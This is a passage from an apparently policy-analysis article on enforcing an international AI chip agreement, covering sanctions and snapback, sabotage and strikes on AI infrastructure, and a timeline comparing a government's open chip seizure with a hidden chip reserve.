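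Removing the fast network links between racks would add more time. Many lawful uses need only enough linked chips to run an existing model. Kokotajlo's interview lists "inference-only retrofit kits", which would restrict chips to that use, among the devices engineers should develop. To restore the network for 100,000 H100s, a government would need about 3,100 switches and 200,000 transceivers. This could take months if it had to order the parts, but might take only weeks if it had them in storage, since installation took weeks at the first Colossus.

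This method works less well with newer equipment. A single rack of 72 GB200s provides about 180 H100-equivalents, and its chips would still have fast links to one another. Techniques for training over slow connections would recover some of the performance lost between racks. The method would also burden lawful developers, who would need separate, closely monitored clusters for any training the agreement allowed.

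### Penalties, sabotage and strikes

Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and disrupt the project by other means if those failed. Sanctions work slowly, and the countries that impose them lose some trade. The United States and China can also veto UN Security Council resolutions, so either could block penalties against itself that needed the Council's approval.

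The Iran deal avoided the Security Council veto with a procedure called snapback. If one of the parties reported a serious breach, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. A similar rule for chips would prevent a veto from blocking penalties, but a government that seized 100,000 chips would have nearly finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP before the sanctions began. Penalties could still deter a government that cared more about its economy than about the model.

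North Korea has carried out an open breakout. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors who were watching its stored reactor fuel, and during 2003 it extracted plutonium from that fuel. Other governments knew at once, but they had not stopped the programme when North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. Warning time helps little if governments cannot agree on a response they are willing to carry out.

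Sabotage is less drastic than bombing. Foreign hackers might corrupt a training run or disable a data centre's cooling. But *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a July 2026 study of attacks on AI infrastructure, warns that such attacks tend to work only once, because each reveals a weakness the defender can repair. The defender may then also disconnect its most important clusters from outside networks.

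The same study modelled military strikes on American and Chinese computing power. Destroying as much as 90 per cent of a country's existing chips delayed advanced AI very little, because the factories kept producing more each year. Attacks on the few advanced chip factories and packaging plants caused up to nearly ten times as much delay, but only if they came early, when there would be the least evidence of danger to justify them. A wider campaign would involve several dozen targets in a country with nuclear weapons. The estimated delay from strikes is roughly one to five years, and no more than three for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

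The defender could also take over the chips that survived. In the model, giving nine-tenths of them to the leading company nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. A strike, or even a blockade of Taiwan, could therefore push a government into the kind of national AI project the attacker feared.

In the model, both countries go on building data centres at full speed. Under a ceiling that also limited chip production, a violator would have more trouble replacing its losses, so strikes should cause longer delays. But the attacker would have to destroy almost all the chips to cause a long delay. If a party had ten million declared chips and 10 per cent survived, the remaining million could still perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. The strikes would have to destroy 99.9 per cent of the original ten million to extend that to a year.

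### Two violations compared

The table compares two violations, each with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a target of 10^26 FLOP. In the seizure, the government spends 30 days secretly preparing its data and code, then expels the monitors. In the other case, it takes chips out of storage and needs 120 days to assemble them. Foreign intelligence finds the site on day 60. Other governments then need 30 days to confirm that the site is a violation, which is unnecessary after a seizure. In both cases, they need 30 days to agree on a response and 30 to carry it out.

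| | Open seizure | Hidden reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to violate | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Discovery | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| Confirmation | Day 30 | Day 90 |
| Agreement on a response | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| Response takes effect | Day 90 | Day 150 |
| Training complete | Day 63 | Day 153 |
| Warning time | 33 days | 93 days |

Other governments learn of the seizure immediately, but their response still comes 27 days too late. Their response to the hidden reserve succeeds with three days to spare, but only because intelligence finds the site early. If the yearly chance of discovery is 40 per cent, they would have only a 19 per cent chance of finding the site before training ended, and would otherwise get no warning. Averaged over all cases, the hidden reserve gives them about 15 days of warning, less than half as much as the seizure.

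A government could combine the two methods. If it disguised half of the training run as lawful work before expelling the monitors, the warning time would fall from 33 days to about 17. It could also add hidden chips to the seized ones once secrecy no longer mattered.

The size of the declared stock makes the largest difference. Governments that need 60 days to agree on a response and carry it out can stop a seizure in time only if the violator can use fewer than about 55,000 chips, or 550,000 for a run of 10^27 FLOP. A remote switch that took effect within a day would raise the 55,000 figure to 3.3 million, if the lock held and a government was willing to use it.
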